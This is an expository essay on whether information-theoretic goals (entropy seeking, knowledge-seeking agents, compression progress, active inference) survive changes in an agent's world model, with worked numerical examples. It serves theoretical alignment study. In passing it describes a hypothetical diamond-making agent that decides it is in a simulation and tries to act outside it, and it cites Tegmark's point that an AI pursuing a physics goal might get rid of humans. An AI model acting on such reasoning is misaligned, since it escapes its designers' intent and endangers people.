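# Do information-theoretic goals survive changes in an agent's world model?

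## What happens to a goal when an agent replaces its model of the world?

In decision theory and AI research, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal. To choose well, it needs a world model, or ontology, which is the set of states, entities and laws it uses to predict its observations. Models of the same thing can differ greatly. An engineer can describe the air in a room by its temperature alone, while a physicist can describe it as about 10²⁷ molecules, each with a position and a velocity. The standard way to give an agent a goal is with a utility function, which assigns a number to every state in the model, with higher numbers for better states. The agent averages the utilities of the states that might follow each action, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the action with the highest average.

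A utility function assigns values only to the states on which it was defined, so if an agent adopts a better model with different states, its goal may no longer assign a value to anything. Peter de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. One of his examples is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In the classical model, temperature depends on how atoms move. In a quantum model, atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, and the old goal doesn't specify which quantum states count as warm.

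Physicists worked out what temperature means in quantum theory, so this crisis has a resolution, even if the agent has no procedure for finding it. Other crises have no resolution, because the new model has no counterpart for the thing the goal was about. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) imagined an AI with the goal of maximising the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but then reaches a full scientific understanding of human beings and finds that there are no souls. Tegmark suspected that goals such as making human life meaningful might turn out to be undefined in the same way.

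Many goals probably fall somewhere between these two. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the agent learns nuclear physics, it can reinterpret "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons", which seems like common sense. But it also has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts toward the goal. The original goal doesn't settle this, because the agent's old model didn't include neutrons.

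Whether goals survive learning matters to the dispute over the orthogonality thesis. As Nick Bostrom states it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the thesis is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on its final goals, meaning the goals that it pursues for their own sake. A superintelligent agent could want nothing except more digits of pi. Bostrom also argues that agents have a reason to protect their final goals from change, though he allows in a footnote that an agent might rewrite its goal to translate it into a new ontology. Learning leaves goals intact if this translation is routine. Otherwise, an agent that learns enough to become very capable may have to alter its goals along the way, and intelligence and goals are not independent. Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* draws roughly this conclusion. It argues against a strong version of orthogonality,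 on which combining a goal with high intelligence adds no difficulty beyond computing how to reach the goal. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) goes further and suggests that a mind rigid enough to keep the goal of making paperclips could not do the radical science that would make it dangerous. That conclusion assumes that an agent can get through an ontological crisis only by being loose about its values. Neither argument would apply to a goal that needed no translation, and information-theoretic goals are the candidates because they refer only to the agent's own probabilities.

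### Measuring information

A probability model assigns a probability to each thing the agent might observe. An agent that is unsure which model is right can hold several at once, with a probability for each. Suppose a box contains two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides, and the agent draws one without looking. Its prior, the set of probabilities it holds before seeing any data, gives each coin 1/2. It tosses the coin and sees heads. Heads had probability 1/2 under the fair coin and 1 under the two-headed coin, so by Bayes's rule its posterior is 1/3 for the fair coin and 2/3 for the other. Tails would have made it certain of the fair coin. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the extreme version, Solomonoff induction, which treats every computer program that prints bits as a model, gives shorter programs more prior probability, and eliminates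 the programs that fail to print each new bit.

Surprisal measures how badly a model predicted an observation. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that observation, $-\log_2 p$, in bits. Heads from a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a six from a fair die about 2.58 bits. Surprisal depends on the model as well as the event. The agent with the box of coins gave heads a probability of 3/4 before the toss, so for that agent heads had a surprisal of only 0.42 bits. Surprisals add up over a series of observations, and the total is also (to within rounding) the length of the message needed to record the series in a code built on the model, so code length and probability are nearly interchangeable in this subject.

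Entropy is the average surprisal a model expects, weighted by the model's own probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die 2.58 bits. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits, so the entropy is 0.47 bits.

Relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, compares two distributions. It is the expected extra code length from using one distribution, $Q$, when another, $P$, holds:

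$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

An agent that treats the nine-in-ten coin as fair uses 1 bit per toss when 0.47 would be enough, so the relative entropy is 0.53 bits. If it instead treats a fair coin as a nine-in-ten coin, the relative entropy is 0.74 bits. Relative entropy is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it depends on which distribution is the true one. It is zero only when the two distributions match, and infinite when $Q$ gives probability zero to an outcome that is possible under $P$.

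Mutual information is the expected reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. Learning whether a die roll is odd or even narrows six equally likely numbers to three. This reduces uncertainty about the number from 2.58 bits to 1.58, so the mutual information between parity and number is 1 bit. In the two-coin example, the agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin it holds. Tossing heads removes very little of this uncertainty, while tossing tails removes all of it. The average reduction is 0.31 bits.

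### A goal carried from four cells to five

De Blanc used relative entropy to translate between world models and tried the method on a deliberately tiny example. His models are finite state machines. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives an observation with probabilities that depend on the new state. Each model consists of one table of transition probabilities for each action and one table of observation probabilities.

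In the example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or at neither, so the two middle cells look alike. Its goal is to be at the right end, so its utility function assigns 1 to that cell and 0 to the others. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells, so its new model has five states but its utility function has only four entries.

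De Blanc's proposal is to find a map φ that sends each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. A new state then inherits the average utility of the old states it maps to:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_r \varphi(r\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(r)$$

The main task is to choose φ. De Blanc wanted the choice to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states were labelled, and he wanted φ to be as close as possible to an isomorphism, an exact one-to-one match. He introduced a second map from the old model to the new and required that each model be able to simulate the other. If the agent starts from a cell in the five-cell model, translates it into the four-cell model, takes a step there and translates back, the result should be close to what the five-cell model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction. A cell and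 its translation should also look alike to the agent. He measured each mismatch by relative entropy, treating the original tables as the truth and the translated ones as the approximation, and looked for the pair of maps that minimized the sum.

The search was a simple hill-climb from random starting points. It got stuck in several different local optima, and de Blanc reported the best result of ten runs:

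| Cell in the new model | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 | Utility it inherits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ends map to the ends, and the new middle cell splits about half and half between the two old middle cells. The goal carries over, so the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor. This agrees with intuition, the only standard de Blanc had to check it against. He allowed that someone might conceivably prefer the cell one step short of the right end, since the corridor had turned out longer than expected.

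A goal about the right end is easy to carry over, though, because the agent can see the right end in both models and no other cell produces that observation. The observation terms alone are enough to match the new right end to the old one. They can't do this for a goal about the middle of the corridor. "Stand in the third cell" would become a utility of 1 for the new fourth cell and about 0.5 for the new third, which is sensible but depends entirely on how the method scores mismatched movements. The translation also loses information. De Blanc observed that mapping into the other model and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is true of the ends and roughly true of the old middle cells, which return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85. But the new middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and lands on each of its neighbours more often.

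De Blanc acknowledged that his method is ad hoc and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay fixed. It covers only models with a finite number of states and becomes intractable when that number is large. He left continuous models and models with different time steps for others, so the method does not cover the temperature example he used to introduce the problem. Four years later, Soares described the work as a preliminary examination and the problem as open.

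Taylor's objection would apply even to a method without these technical limits. In the discussion under *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she grants that one could define a measure of how far a translation warps the old model and then minimise it. But she asks why anyone should trust the measure, since picking one looks more like having a preference than being rational. De Blanc's total is such a measure. It gives movements and observations equal weight, and it uses relative entropy in one direction rather than the other. These choices matter little in the corridor, because every reasonable choice puts the agent at the right end. They could matter a lot for carbon-14 or the soul, and then the agent's new goal would depend partly on who designed the translation.

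### Three senses in which a goal can survive

A goal can survive a change of model in three senses: its formula is still defined for the new model, it gives the same number as before, or it ranks the available actions in the same order. People who say that a goal survives often have only one of these in mind, but a goal can easily survive in one sense and not another.

A goal can stay defined and still be useless. An Arbital entry describes a diamond-making agent that sees the results of quantum experiments but can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms. Its utility function stays defined because every world it can conceive of contains classical carbon. The agent concludes that it lives in a universe of classical atoms, where a vast computer simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. It then tries to make diamond outside the simulation.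 The entry also points out that an agent whose utility function is defined on worlds made of quarks, but gives them all the same value, behaves exactly like an agent that thinks such worlds are impossible. In either case, nothing that happens in those worlds can affect the agent's choice.

An agent's expected utilities can change without changing what it does. Suppose an agent can choose between two bets on a fair coin. Bet A pays 6 on heads and nothing on tails, for an average of 3. Bet B pays 2 on heads and 3 on tails, for an average of 2.5, so the agent takes A. If we double the weight it gives to heads relative to tails, so that heads has probability 2/3 and tails 1/3, and halve the utility of everything that happens on heads, the averages become 2 and about 1.67. Both are two thirds of what they were, and the agent still takes A. Taylor gives the general version of this calculation in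 *The Obliqueness Thesis*. One can shift an agent's probabilities towards any set of worlds and shrink its utilities in those worlds to compensate. This multiplies every expected utility by the same positive constant, so no observer could tell the original agent from the altered one by their choices.

An agent chooses by comparing the expected values of its actions, so its behaviour depends on how they rank. Multiplying every expected value by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, preserves the ranking, but adding a constant that differs from one action to another can change it. The ranking of actions can also change when the ranking of outcomes stays the same. For example, a certain payment of 3.5 beats bet A's average of 3. Squaring all the payoffs keeps them in the same order, but the bet is now better, with an average of 18 against 12.25 for the certain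 payment.

The number does matter in some settings. If a designer adds a reward for gaining information to a reward for finishing a task, doubling the information term changes how the agent trades one reward against the other. The number also matters for an agent that stops exploring once its expected gain falls below a fixed threshold. In both cases, changing the number changes how the agent ranks its actions overall.

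An agent's ranking can also change while its goal survives. For example, an agent that wants to reach the station will take another road if it learns that the bridge is closed. A fair test therefore has to separate the effects of what the agent has learned from the effects of the model's new form. This is easiest when the old and new models make identical predictions, because any difference in ranking must then come from how the goal depends on the model's form.

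### The kinds of model change

A thesis from the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that researchers have treated as one problem what is really a family of them, which differ in difficulty and need different methods. The same caution applies to any claim that a type of goal survives a change of model. A goal might come through one kind of change untouched and fail under another, and at least eight kinds are worth separating:

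- Relabelling. The states stay the same and get new names, as when someone numbers the cells of the corridor from the right.
- New variables. The agent describes a continuous quantity on a different scale, for example a cube by its volume where it had used the length of a side.
- Finer or coarser states. Four cells become five, or an agent that tracked the number on a die now tracks only whether it is odd. Arbital expects practical agents to meet something close to this early, because they will find more efficient ways to represent diamonds long before they discover new physics.
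- New explanations of the same observations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study two agents that agree on every prediction about a set of observations but explain them by different latent variables, meaning quantities that a model uses and nobody observes.
- A new language. Solomonoff induction favours short programs, and how short a program is depends on the programming language.
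- More computing power. The agent keeps its hypotheses and can work out more of what follows from them. A string of bits that looked like coin tosses may turn out to be the binary digits of pi.
- New possibilities. The agent comes to consider hypotheses that its old model could not express, as an agent limited to classical atoms would have to do to understand a quantum experiment.
- Changes to the agent itself. It gains a sensor, loses some memory, rewrites its own code, or comes to model itself as one more part of the physical world. De Blanc's method rules these out from the start by holding sensors and actions fixed.

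## What do information goals measure, and why are they said to survive?

Some information-theoretic goals lead an agent to seek observations it can't predict, some lead it to avoid them, and others lead it to seek only observations it can learn from. In each case, the agent computes the goal from its own probabilities or code lengths. Whether the goal survives a change of model depends on which probabilities go into the formula.

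One example can illustrate all of them. An agent can draw a ball from one of three urns, look at it and put it back. The urn labelled A holds only red balls, and the urn labelled B holds red and blue balls in equal numbers. The third urn has no label, and the agent knows only that its contents match A or B, with a probability of 1/2 each. For this third urn, red has the same probability and surprisal as heads in the box of two coins (3/4 and 0.415 bits), and blue has the same as tails (1/4 and 2 bits).

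### Entropy and information gain

An entropy-seeking agent wants to see things it considers unlikely. It holds a set of hypotheses about its environment, each with a weight $w_\nu$, and averages their predictions into a mixture, $\xi(e)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e)$, where $\nu(e)$ is the probability that hypothesis $\nu$ gives to observation $e$. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value of a plan to this agent as the surprisal it expects under the mixture:

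$$V_{\text{Ent}}=\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[-\log_2 \xi(e)\right]$$

This agent expects 0.811 bits from a draw from the unlabelled urn, zero from urn A and 1 bit from urn B. It therefore keeps drawing from urn B, although it already knows everything about that urn. These values depend on the agent's hypotheses, their weights and which observations it can tell apart. An agent that couldn't distinguish red from blue would expect zero bits from all three urns.

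Information gain measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. It is the relative entropy from the beliefs before the observation to the beliefs after it. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, defined an agent called KL-KSA (for Kullback–Leibler knowledge-seeking agent) whose only goal is to gather as much of this as possible. Its expected gain from one observation is

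$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}]=\sum_e \xi(e)\,D\big(w(\cdot\mid e)\,\|\,w\big)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,D(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$$

Drawing a red ball from the unlabelled urn moves the agent from even odds to a 2/3 probability for A, a gain of 0.082 bits. Drawing a blue ball proves that the urn matches B, a gain of 1 bit. Weighted by the probability of each colour, the expected gain is 0.311 bits. The right-hand form of the equation, which also appears in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), instead measures how far each hypothesis's predictions are from the mixture's. This is 0.415 bits for A and 0.208 bits for B, and the average is again 0.311 bits. Drawing from a labelled urn gains no information, so KL-KSA draws from the unlabelled one.

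The entropy seeker's 0.811 bits for the same urn are the sum of these 0.311 bits and 0.5 bits of noise. The noise is the uncertainty about the colour that the agent would expect to still have after learning which urn it was. If every hypothesis is deterministic, there is no noise and, as Leike notes, the two goals coincide.

Leike defines the gain from a single observation as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. This has the same expected value as the relative entropy but can differ from it on any one draw. Suppose the agent had started with a probability of only 0.1 for A. A red ball raises this to 0.18, so the agent is less sure which urn it has, and the entropy of its beliefs rises by 0.215 bits. By Leike's measure, it has lost information. Relative entropy gives a gain of 0.044 bits and can never be negative, a property that *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General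 Environments* (2019) relies on in its main proof. Averaged over both colours, each measure gives 0.093 bits.

An agent that plans by expected gain will therefore make the same choices under either definition, but one that learns from the rewards it actually receives may not. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) uses reduced uncertainty as a training reward for language models that look up documents to answer questions. It proves that the expected gain is never negative for a consistent Bayesian, and warns that the realised gain can be negative because language models aren't perfect Bayesians. But the red ball made a perfect Bayesian less certain too, so a reward for falling entropy would penalise that draw even though the agent updated correctly.

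### Compression progress

KL-KSA is an ideal reasoner that sees at once everything its data imply. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, starts from an agent with limited computing power, which stores its whole history of actions and observations and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Whenever it finds one, it earns a reward equal to the number of bits it has saved:

$$r=L_{\text{old}}(h)-L_{\text{new}}(h)$$

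Here $L(h)$ is the length of the encoded history $h$. A separate algorithm then learns which actions tend to lead to such rewards. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) proposes nearly the same formula for current AI agents, subtracting the new model's prediction loss from the old model's loss on the same data.

Schmidhuber's example of a large saving is Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that reduces the number of bits needed to record any falling apple. General relativity saved more bits by explaining observations that deviated from Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber extends the theory to art, music and jokes. He says an observer finds something beautiful if it takes few bits to encode, and interesting while that number is still falling. Interestingness is therefore the rate of change of beauty. In this theory, a face close to the average of the faces someone has seen is beautiful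 to them because they need to encode only its deviations from that average, but it stops being interesting once they have nothing left to learn from it.

Schmidhuber rejects surprisal as a measure of interest. An agent that stays in a dark room soon predicts everything it sees, and an agent in front of a screen of white noise can predict almost nothing. Both should be bored, because neither can improve its compression.

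The agent initially needs 0.415 bits to record a red ball from the unlabelled urn. After seeing one, it gives red a probability of 5/6, and the same record takes 0.263 bits, a saving of 0.152 bits. The record of a blue ball shrinks from 2 bits to 1. The average saving is 0.364 bits, not counting the bits needed to describe the new model. The agent saves nothing with the labelled urns. Compression progress therefore ranks the urns in the same order as information gain, though the values differ slightly.

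The two goals differ when an agent learns by thinking. Suppose the agent has drawn a hundred balls that alternate between red and blue, and has stored the sequence as a hundred bits, as if it were random. If it notices the pattern, it can replace most of those bits with a short rule and receive a large compression-progress reward without drawing another ball. KL-KSA gets no reward for this because it gains information only from observations. Compression progress depends on which compressor the agent has at the time and how much computation the agent can use to improve it.

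### Surprise and free energy

Active inference, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, seems to ask for the opposite of curiosity. Its agents try to keep surprisal low. Computing surprisal exactly can be intractable, so they work with variational free energy, an upper bound on it:

$$F=-\log_2 p(e)+D\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid e)\big)$$

The distribution $q$ is the agent's belief after the observation, and $p(\cdot\mid e)$ is the correct belief under Bayes's rule. If the agent sees a red ball from the unlabelled urn and updates correctly, its free energy equals the surprisal, 0.415 bits. If it keeps even odds, its free energy is 0.5 bits. Better beliefs can lower free energy only as far as the surprisal. To lower it further, the agent has to act to get less surprising observations. An agent with only this goal would draw from urn A forever, the equivalent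 of staying in Schmidhuber's dark room.

In practice these agents choose actions by their expected free energy, which includes more than surprise. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, separate its terms. Their formula for the version that Friston and colleagues published in 2015 can be rearranged into

$$G=-\,I(\text{observation};\text{hidden state})-\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p^*(e)\right]$$

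The agent picks the action with the lowest $G$. The mutual information is how much it expects to learn about the hidden state of the world, here which urn it is drawing from. The distribution $p^*$ describes the observations it prefers, and somebody has to specify it. Some later versions also include how much the agent expects to learn about its model's parameters, a term that Biehl and colleagues identify with KL-KSA's information gain.

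The table gives the values in bits for one draw. The last two rows use the formula for $G$, first with no preference between colours and then with a preferred distribution of nine reds to one blue.

| Goal | Unlabelled urn | Urn A | Urn B | Agent draws from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek entropy (higher is better) | 0.811 | 0 | 1 | B |
| Gain information (higher is better) | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | Unlabelled |
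| Make compression progress (higher is better) | 0.364 | 0 | 0 | Unlabelled |
| Avoid surprise (lower is better) | 0.811 | 0 | 1 | A |
| Lower expected free energy, colours equal (lower is better) | 0.689 | 1 | 1 | Unlabelled |
| Lower expected free energy, red preferred (lower is better) | 0.633 | 0.152 | 1.737 | A |

An active inference agent that doesn't care about colour is as curious as KL-KSA. As its preference for red grows, it gives up more information to see red, and once red's share of the preferred distribution passes about 70 percent, it stops exploring and draws from urn A. This preference is a goal about things in the world, even though it is written as a probability distribution, so any argument that information goals survive a change of model applies to only part of expected free energy.

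What the agent does without its preferences depends on how one splits the formula. Dropping the last term of $G$ as written above leaves the mutual information, and the agent still draws from the unlabelled urn. Biehl and colleagues write the same quantity as the expected noise plus the relative entropy between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. Dropping that relative entropy leaves only the noise, which is 0.5 bits for the unlabelled urn, 0 for A and 1 for B, so the agent goes back to urn A. If the relative entropy stays and the agent prefers red and blue equally, it draws from the unlabelled urn again, but its preferences are still defined over a particular list of observations. If the agent gains a sensor that detects ten colours, someone has to extend the list.

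### What knowledge-seeking agents provably learn

The theorems about these goals concern ideal agents modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a reward-seeking agent. AIXI predicts by a version of Solomonoff induction and maximises the reward it expects, but it doesn't explore enough. Aslanides (2016) explains in *AIXIJS* that such an agent eventually decides that its policy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worth the reward it would give up. A knowledge-seeking agent is the same Bayesian agent with a different utility function. It has no reward other than information, so it never has to weigh exploration against anything else.

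According to the summary in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), both the entropy seeker and KL-KSA are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments. This means that the value of the agent's behaviour, measured by its own goal, almost surely converges to the best value it could get. Aslanides states the KL-KSA result for general environments, which can be noisy. KL-KSA also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, whereas a reward-seeking Bayesian agent learns the value of the policy it follows but may never find out what would have happened otherwise. KL-KSA has a reason to try actions whose outcomes its hypotheses disagree about, because it expects to gain information from them.

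The two knowledge seekers respond differently to noise. Aslanides describes an entropy seeker in front of a detuned television, where each new pattern of static is so improbable that the agent prefers watching it to exploring the rest of the world. In an experiment in a small grid world, the entropy-seeking agents got stuck on a source of noise and stopped exploring, while KL-KSA explored normally. Orseau and colleagues proved in general that KL-KSA doesn't treat noise as information. They also showed that it avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. Asymptotic optimality alone is a weak guarantee in a world with traps. As Aslanides points out, every policy counts as optimal once the agent has fallen into one, because no policy can do better from there.

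An agent can learn to predict without becoming certain. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green until next Tuesday and blue afterwards. No observation made before Tuesday can refute it, and there is always another hypothesis with a later date.

The entropy seeker's results also depend on whether its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. They can add up to less because Solomonoff's prior gives some probability to the observations stopping. Leike and Hutter describe an agent choosing between two actions in one of two possible environments. Action α would reveal which environment it is in, but produces an observation only one time in ten. Action β produces an observation half the time, but it is the same one in both environments. If the agent calculates entropy without rescaling, α is worth 0.43 bits and β 0.5 bits, so it chooses β and learns nothing. If it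 rescales first, α is worth 1 bit and β nothing. The ranking of the actions reverses, even though both versions of the goal are defined and the environments are the same.

For some proposed agents, the number of bits matters as well as the ranking. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp normally pursues reward, but switches to KL-KSA's policy when its expected information gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time. Csaky's proposed agent subtracts penalties for sensing, acting, computing and remembering from its compression reward, so bits, energy and time must be put on a common scale.

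No computer can run the ideal agents exactly. Leike and Hutter proved that versions arbitrarily close to optimal are limit computable, meaning a program could keep revising its answer until it was right, but there would be no general way to tell when that had happened.

More importantly, the theorems assume that the agent's set of hypotheses includes the true environment and never changes. They show that KL-KSA learns well within a world model, but not what happens when it replaces that model. An agent that starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis would never need a replacement if the world is computable, but any agent that someone can actually build starts with far fewer.

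### The argument from the agent's own model

The people who proposed these goals mostly wanted agents that needed no instructions. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, objected that AIXI depends on a "teacher" to define its tasks through rewards, and so isn't fully autonomous. The knowledge-seeking agent needs no teacher and no arbitrary rewards, because its goal is to explore its world completely. Biehl and colleagues make a similar point about a wider family of goals that includes active inference and knowledge seeking. The definitions of these goals depend only on how the agent and its environment interact, not on meanings fixed in advance.

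This independence is also the best reason to expect the goals to survive a change of model. When the diamond-making agent learns nuclear physics, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts, and its old goal doesn't settle the question. KL-KSA faces no such decision. Its formula takes a set of hypotheses, a weight for each and the probabilities they give to observations, whatever the hypotheses are about, so the agent can put its new hypotheses into the same formula. This argument seems right for any change that leaves the agent with a coherent set of probabilities, and it establishes that the goal is still defined.

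It doesn't establish that the goal gives the same number or ranks actions the same way. Aslanides writes that knowledge is an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior". This qualification matters little for Orseau's complaint about arbitrary rewards, since any two people who agree on the hypotheses and their weights will calculate the same information gain. It matters much more for an agent in an ontological crisis, because the model class changes and the prior has to change with it. Even with the same hypotheses, the expected gain from the unlabelled urn fell from 0.311 bits to 0.093 bits when the agent began with a probability of 0.1 for A instead of 0.5.

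Schmidhuber calls beauty and interestingness subjective. This is compatible with Aslanides's claim, though it sounds like the opposite, because the number varies between observers but is fixed for any given observer. Csaky makes the same point by noting that someone living a thousand years ago could hardly have been curious about differential topology. That person and a modern mathematician might both want to compress what they know, yet they would spend their days very differently. Some of this difference is an ordinary effect of learning, as when someone takes another road after finding out that a bridge is closed.

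### Tegmark's argument from physics

Tegmark makes a similar-sounding claim on different grounds. In his paper with the souls example, he argues that, of the goals we can currently program, only those expressed purely in physical quantities are guaranteed to stay well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent. His examples are particle arrangements, energy, entropy and "causal entropy", a measure of how many futures remain open. He adds that we have no reason to think any such goal would be desirable. Maximising ordinary entropy leads to heat death, a uniform state in which nothing changes. Humans aren't the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so an AI pursuing one could probably do better by getting rid of us.

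Tegmark argues that these quantities are facts of physics, so a more accurate model will still contain them. The case for KL-KSA is that information gain is defined relative to whatever model the agent has, so it will always be defined. Either argument could fail while the other held. If a future physics had no place for particles, a goal about particle arrangements would become undefined, like the goal about souls, but information gain would not. Even if today's physics turned out to be final, the information an agent gained by looking inside a room would depend on its beliefs, whereas the energy in the room would not. Tegmark's longer list of quantities that seem likely to be definable includes both the computational capacity of the universe, which is a fact about matter, and the AI's ability to predict the future, which depends partly on the AI's model.

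Entropy is the most interesting item on the list because it appears in both arguments. Tegmark specifies coarse-grained entropy. To calculate it, a physicist groups a system's exact arrangements into classes whose members look the same at a chosen level of detail, then takes the logarithm of the number of arrangements in the system's class. Without the grouping, each exact arrangement would be in a class of its own and the entropy would always be zero.

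Four molecules in a box with two halves are enough to show how much depends on the grouping. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the entropy of the box and knows only how many molecules are in each half. There are six ways to have two in each half, which gives an entropy of 2.58 bits, and four ways to have one on the left and three on the right, which gives 2 bits. The agent then discovers that two of the molecules are a heavy isotope and two a light one, and starts counting them separately. Suppose it can choose between two arrangements:

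| Arrangement | Entropy, isotopes counted together | Entropy, isotopes counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Both heavy molecules left, both light molecules right | 2.58 bits | 0 bits |
| One heavy molecule left, the other three right | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The agent used to prefer the arrangement in the top row and now prefers the one below it, although nothing in the box has changed and its goal is still defined and still about physics.

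Tegmark claimed only that such goals stay well defined, and the example doesn't refute that. The change would also make little difference to an agent free to choose any arrangement, because one heavy and one light molecule in each half has the highest entropy under either way of counting. In a large system, most reasonable groupings give a thoroughly mixed state the highest entropy or close to it, so heat death would probably remain the goal of an entropy maximiser through many changes of model. The problem arises for an agent that can't reach the highest-entropy state and has to choose among states with lower entropy.

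Someone also has to choose the grouping. Physicists usually base it on what they can measure or control, which changes as their instruments improve. If a designer fixes the grouping in advance, the goal contains categories from the designer's world model, and the agent may have to translate them just as it would have to translate "carbon atom". If the agent updates the grouping as it learns, it doesn't have to translate anything, but the entropy then depends on the agent's model as well as on the gas. Calling entropy a physical quantity therefore doesn't guarantee that its value will stay the same when the model changes.

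## Do the numbers change when the same world is described in other variables?

When the agent with the box of molecules started counting isotopes separately, its preferred arrangement changed, although nothing in the box had changed. Smaller changes of description can have the same effect. For example, an agent might record the area of a square instead of the length of its side, which gives it the same information. If its choice then changes, the goal's formula must be the cause, because the agent has learned nothing new.

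### Relabelling and splitting states

Discrete entropy depends only on the list of probabilities, so relabelling the states does not change it. An agent that numbers the cells of a corridor from the right has the same entropy and the same ranking of actions as one that numbers them from the left.

Splitting states does change entropy. By the chain rule,

$$H(X,Y)=H(X)+H(Y\mid X),$$

the entropy of a finer description is the entropy of the coarser one plus the average uncertainty about the added detail. A fair two-state variable has an entropy of 1 bit. If the agent splits one of the states into four equally likely ones, it has 2 bits of further uncertainty half the time, and the total rises to 2 bits.

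This is enough to redirect an entropy-seeking agent. In the urn example, the agent drew from urn B, which holds red and blue balls in equal numbers. Suppose the red balls come in four shades, equally common wherever there are red balls, and the agent starts recording them. The shade adds 2 bits to every red draw. The entropy of a draw rises from 0 bits to 2 for urn A, where every ball is red, from 1 to 2 for urn B, and from 0.811 to 2.311 for the unlabelled urn, so the agent switches to the unlabelled urn. If it could distinguish sixteen shades, it would prefer urn A. The shades don't affect the choice of the information seeker KL-KSA, because red balls have the same mix of shades under both of its hypotheses. It expects 0.311 bits of information from the unlabelled urn however many shades it records.

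### Lengths and areas

A continuous quantity has infinitely many possible values, each with probability zero, so a model gives it a density, meaning a probability per unit of length, area or whatever the agent is measuring. Differential entropy applies the entropy formula to the density:

$$h(X)=-\int p(x)\log_2 p(x)\,dx$$

Suppose an agent that seeks high entropy can run one of two machines that cut square tiles. Machine A cuts tiles with sides between 0 and 2 cm, and machine B cuts tiles with sides between 9 and 10.5 cm, with all lengths in each range equally likely. The differential entropy of a uniform distribution is the logarithm of the width of its range, which is 1 bit for A and 0.585 bits for B, so the agent runs machine A.

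The agent then switches to recording areas. Tiles from A have areas between 0 and 4 cm², and tiles from B between 81 and 110.25 cm², a much wider range. In general, if $y$ is an invertible function of $x$,

$$h(Y)=h(X)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\left|\frac{dy}{dx}\right|\right]$$

The derivative (the Jacobian when there are several variables) measures how much the new variable stretches the old one at each point. Squaring stretches long sides more than short ones. The extra term averages 0.557 bits for A and 4.284 for B, so the entropies become about 1.56 and 4.87 bits. The entropy seeker now runs machine B, even though both machines cut the same tiles as before.

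Changing the units is usually safer, because it scales every length by the same factor. Switching from centimetres to millimetres adds 3.32 bits to each machine's entropy. Switching to metres makes both entropies negative, −5.64 bits for A and −6.06 for B. In either case A's entropy is still 0.415 bits higher. But a change of units can alter an agent's choice if the actions produce different numbers of measurements. For example, an agent choosing between one tile from A and two from B takes the two tiles if it measures in centimetres (1 bit against 1.17) and the one tile if it measures in metres (−5.64 bits against −12.12).

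Real instruments have finite resolution, so their readings are discrete and rewriting them in other units or variables does not change their entropy. The entropy seeker's choice of machine still depends on how someone spaced the instrument's marks. A ruler with millimetre marks gives 20 equally likely readings for A and 15 for B, or 4.32 and 3.91 bits, and squaring the readings only relabels them. But a scale that weighs the tiles responds to area, and if its marks correspond to steps of 0.1 cm², the entropies are about 5 bits for A and 8 for B.

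### Measures that survive a change of variable

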